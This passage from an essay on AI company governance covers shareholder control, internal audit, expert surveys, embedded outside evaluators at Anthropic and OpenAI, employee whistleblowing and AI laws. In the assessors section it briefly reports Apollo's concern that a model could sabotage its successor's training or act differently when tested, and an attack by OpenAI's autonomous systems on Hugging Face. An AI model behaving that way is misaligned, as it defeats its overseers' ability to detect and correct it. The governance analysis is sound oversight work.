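Shareholder activists have less influence at companies like these. Investors in a listed company can usually put a resolution to a vote, although the vote is often only advisory. In 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI, and the resolution won more than a third of the votes but failed. Apple has one vote per share, so other investors could have passed it, and management had a reason to take such a large minority seriously.

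At Anthropic, the same campaign would have to win over the founders. If 80% of Class A votes supported a resolution but the founders voted their share against it, the resolution would get about 40% of the total vote (0.8 × 49.9%) and fail. Amazon and Google couldn't help, because their Class N shares have no vote on such matters. A strong result might still embarrass the company, but activists could get the same publicity without owning any shares.

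Founder control is spreading. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have opposed such structures for years, but Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The structure may not be the cause, since successful founders may be better placed to demand control. Either way, investors have little financial reason to refuse the shares.

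The loss of shareholder power partly serves Baum and Schuett's purposes. Investors who could press an AI company to be more cautious could also press it to drop a safeguard that cuts into profits, and they would often gain more from dropping the safeguard. Anthropic's founders can defeat either kind of campaign. Shareholder activism looks more useful at listed companies without a controlling founder, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which supply computing power to the leading AI developers and own large stakes in them.

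## Employees, internal risk management and outside assessors

Directors and trustees get most of their information from the managers they are meant to oversee. Baum and Schuett list several ideas that could keep directors and trustees better informed, including risk management teams, oversight boards and whistleblowing. Employees can also put pressure on management directly, as Google's staff did over Project Maven.

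### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett adapted a model standard in finance and aviation. Product teams are responsible for the risks of what they build, and specialist teams support and challenge them. Internal audit, a permanent team inside the company that is independent of senior management, checks everyone's work and reports to the board.

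Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes code and might also help people break into computer systems.

1. **The research lead** tests how well the model can attack systems, restricts what users can do with it and reports the remaining risk to the executive in charge. The lead also wants to release on time.
2. **The risk management team**, under a chief risk officer, supplies expertise on cyberattacks that the researchers lack. It might ask whether the tests covered a patient attacker with several accounts. Lawyers check the release against the relevant rules.
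3. **Internal auditors** check whether both teams followed company policy and whether the policy works. They may hire outsiders to look for risks that everyone missed. They report shortcomings to the board's audit committee, which consists mainly of directors who aren't executives.

If auditors warn the board directly, it can order a delay or, if managers keep putting profit ahead of safety, replace the chief executive. If the auditors reported to the chief executive instead, their warning might never reach the board.

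Critics say the model can create a false sense of security, because each team may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Risk managers may also not realise that they see only what the product teams choose to show them. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany reported that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This does not show that internal audit would catch a dangerous AI system, and Schuett concedes that the case for the model is largely theoretical.

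An ethics board could share the auditors' work if it is independent of management. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier break the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. Management can ignore a board that only gives advice, but may be reluctant to create one that can overrule management. Companies do sometimes accept a body with binding power, as OpenAI did with its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

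### What 51 experts agreed on

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded (55.4%). Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed.

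| Practice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Set up an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 1.0 |
| Notify other developers before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

Respondents supported the practices closest to the three lines of defence, but not as strongly as they supported testing the models themselves. About a quarter answered "I don't know" about company-wide risk management, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many didn't know what it was. Company staff, who made up about half the sample, agreed with the practices more than academics did, so the companies' own experts did not seem to be the obstacle to adopting them.

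The 2021 post called for an evaluation of which opportunities matter most, and this survey doesn't provide one. Respondents could strongly agree with all 50 practices without having to choose between them. Someone who thought internal audit would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10%, and a published governance chart by 0.01%, could give both the top rating. The statements were also abstract, which probably raised agreement, and respondents gave no reasons for their ratings. Ranking the practices by impact would require estimates of how much each one reduces risk and what it costs, or at least a question that made respondents choose, such as how they would divide $10 million among the practices.

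### Companies can rewrite their own rules

Neither agreement in a survey nor a company's own safety framework binds the company. Pausing development had a mean rating of 1.6 in the survey, but Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Internal auditors could not have prevented this by checking compliance. If they had found Anthropic continuing development in January when the policy required a pause, they could have reported a breach, but by March the same conduct might have complied with the new version.

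Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for helping with novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews and redacts its risk reports. Revisions can improve thresholds as companies learn more about their models, but the company that sets a threshold also benefits if its models stay below it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

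### Assessors inside the company

Schuett thought outside audits should complement internal audit because outsiders lack context, companies may not share sensitive information with them, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Companies now try to overcome these weaknesses with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get access to internal systems and staff.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators who see only the finished model start too late. A misaligned model could do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,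 where the problem arose long before the final version and so tests of that version could not have caught it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised the same at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors whose terms differ considerably: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

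*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describe METR's arrangement with Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms with OpenAI, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) sets out Transluce's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
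|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; staff remarks only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish the point independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
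| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But EconoTimes'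 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo warned in early December that the limits might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

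OpenAI's pilot fits Schuett's model in one respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes over access there too. The assessors will therefore report to people who can stop a release, much as internal auditors would. The public will see less of the findings and may see them later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means the public waits longer for bad news.

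### What METR found

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before it began working on site there. Anthropic released a METR review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research.

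The October review covered a different danger, that Anthropic's models might pursue goals of their own in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't redact any of it.

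The outside assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. That reassurance may not last, since Anthropic keeps making its models more capable. The assessors gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their access was modest, but it included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

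In November, METR published the results of a deeper investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Although deeper access let METR check more of Anthropic's claims, readers could verify less of the resulting report.

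Readers therefore need to trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they shouldn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR's reviews in May and October are evidence that these ties don't make it uncritical. But Gyges also objects to Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. That objection is right, since a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing a bad report.

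### Employees who warn, and employees who leave

Employees already have the access that outside assessors have to negotiate for, but they may not be free to talk about what they see. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

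The letter asked companies for four things:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Like internal audit, the second request would give directors a source of information that doesn't pass through management, but it would cost much less.

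Some employees have resigned instead. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Neither Robinson's accusation nor OpenAI's reply contains much detail about particular decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right, though an assessor who could interview Robinson's former colleagues might be able to.

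On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice is nearly the opposite of Baum and Schuett's, which is to build expertise partly through governance jobs at AI companies.

Leaving makes sense if safety staff mainly make a company look responsible while management overrules them. It can also draw public attention, as Coxon's resignation did. But a person can resign only once, and the company may hire someone less cautious. All three lines of defence and outside assessors need capable people inside the company. Von Arx told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. If everyone who worries about safety left, METR would have fewer people to ask.

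The two kinds of advice are easier to reconcile over a whole career. Beth Barnes, one of the three METR reviewers in October, worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Schuett interned at DeepMind. Both took what they had learned to organisations that study the companies from outside. The post's advice is stronger for jobs in which someone can reach the board or speak freely to assessors than for jobs in which they can only write reports that management may ignore.

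Employees may also have less power in future. The 2021 survey paper raised the concern that a growing supply of trained people could weaken employees' bargaining position, but AI itself now looks like the bigger threat. NPR reported that METR's November assessment found AI was significantly speeding up model development at Anthropic. A company whose AI systems did most of the research might survive the kind of walkout that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

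If a company had fewer employees, whistleblowers would keep more of their influence than strikers, since one person with the right document can be enough to expose a problem. But there would also be fewer potential witnesses, which would make access for outsiders more important.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Lawmakers have made some of these practices compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

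The law meets part of what the 2024 letter asked for. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, even if no one has broken a law. An engineer in another department doesn't get the same protection for reporting a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors and officers.

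SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment under the law, as long as it explained why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also doesn't require outside assessors, though Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them.

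The European Union's rules are stricter. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, which signatories can use to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

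The code nearly makes Schuett's model standard practice. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for owning systemic risks, for supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and for giving the board independent assurance that the process works. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, tell staff about their whistleblower policy, and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework whenever they change it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
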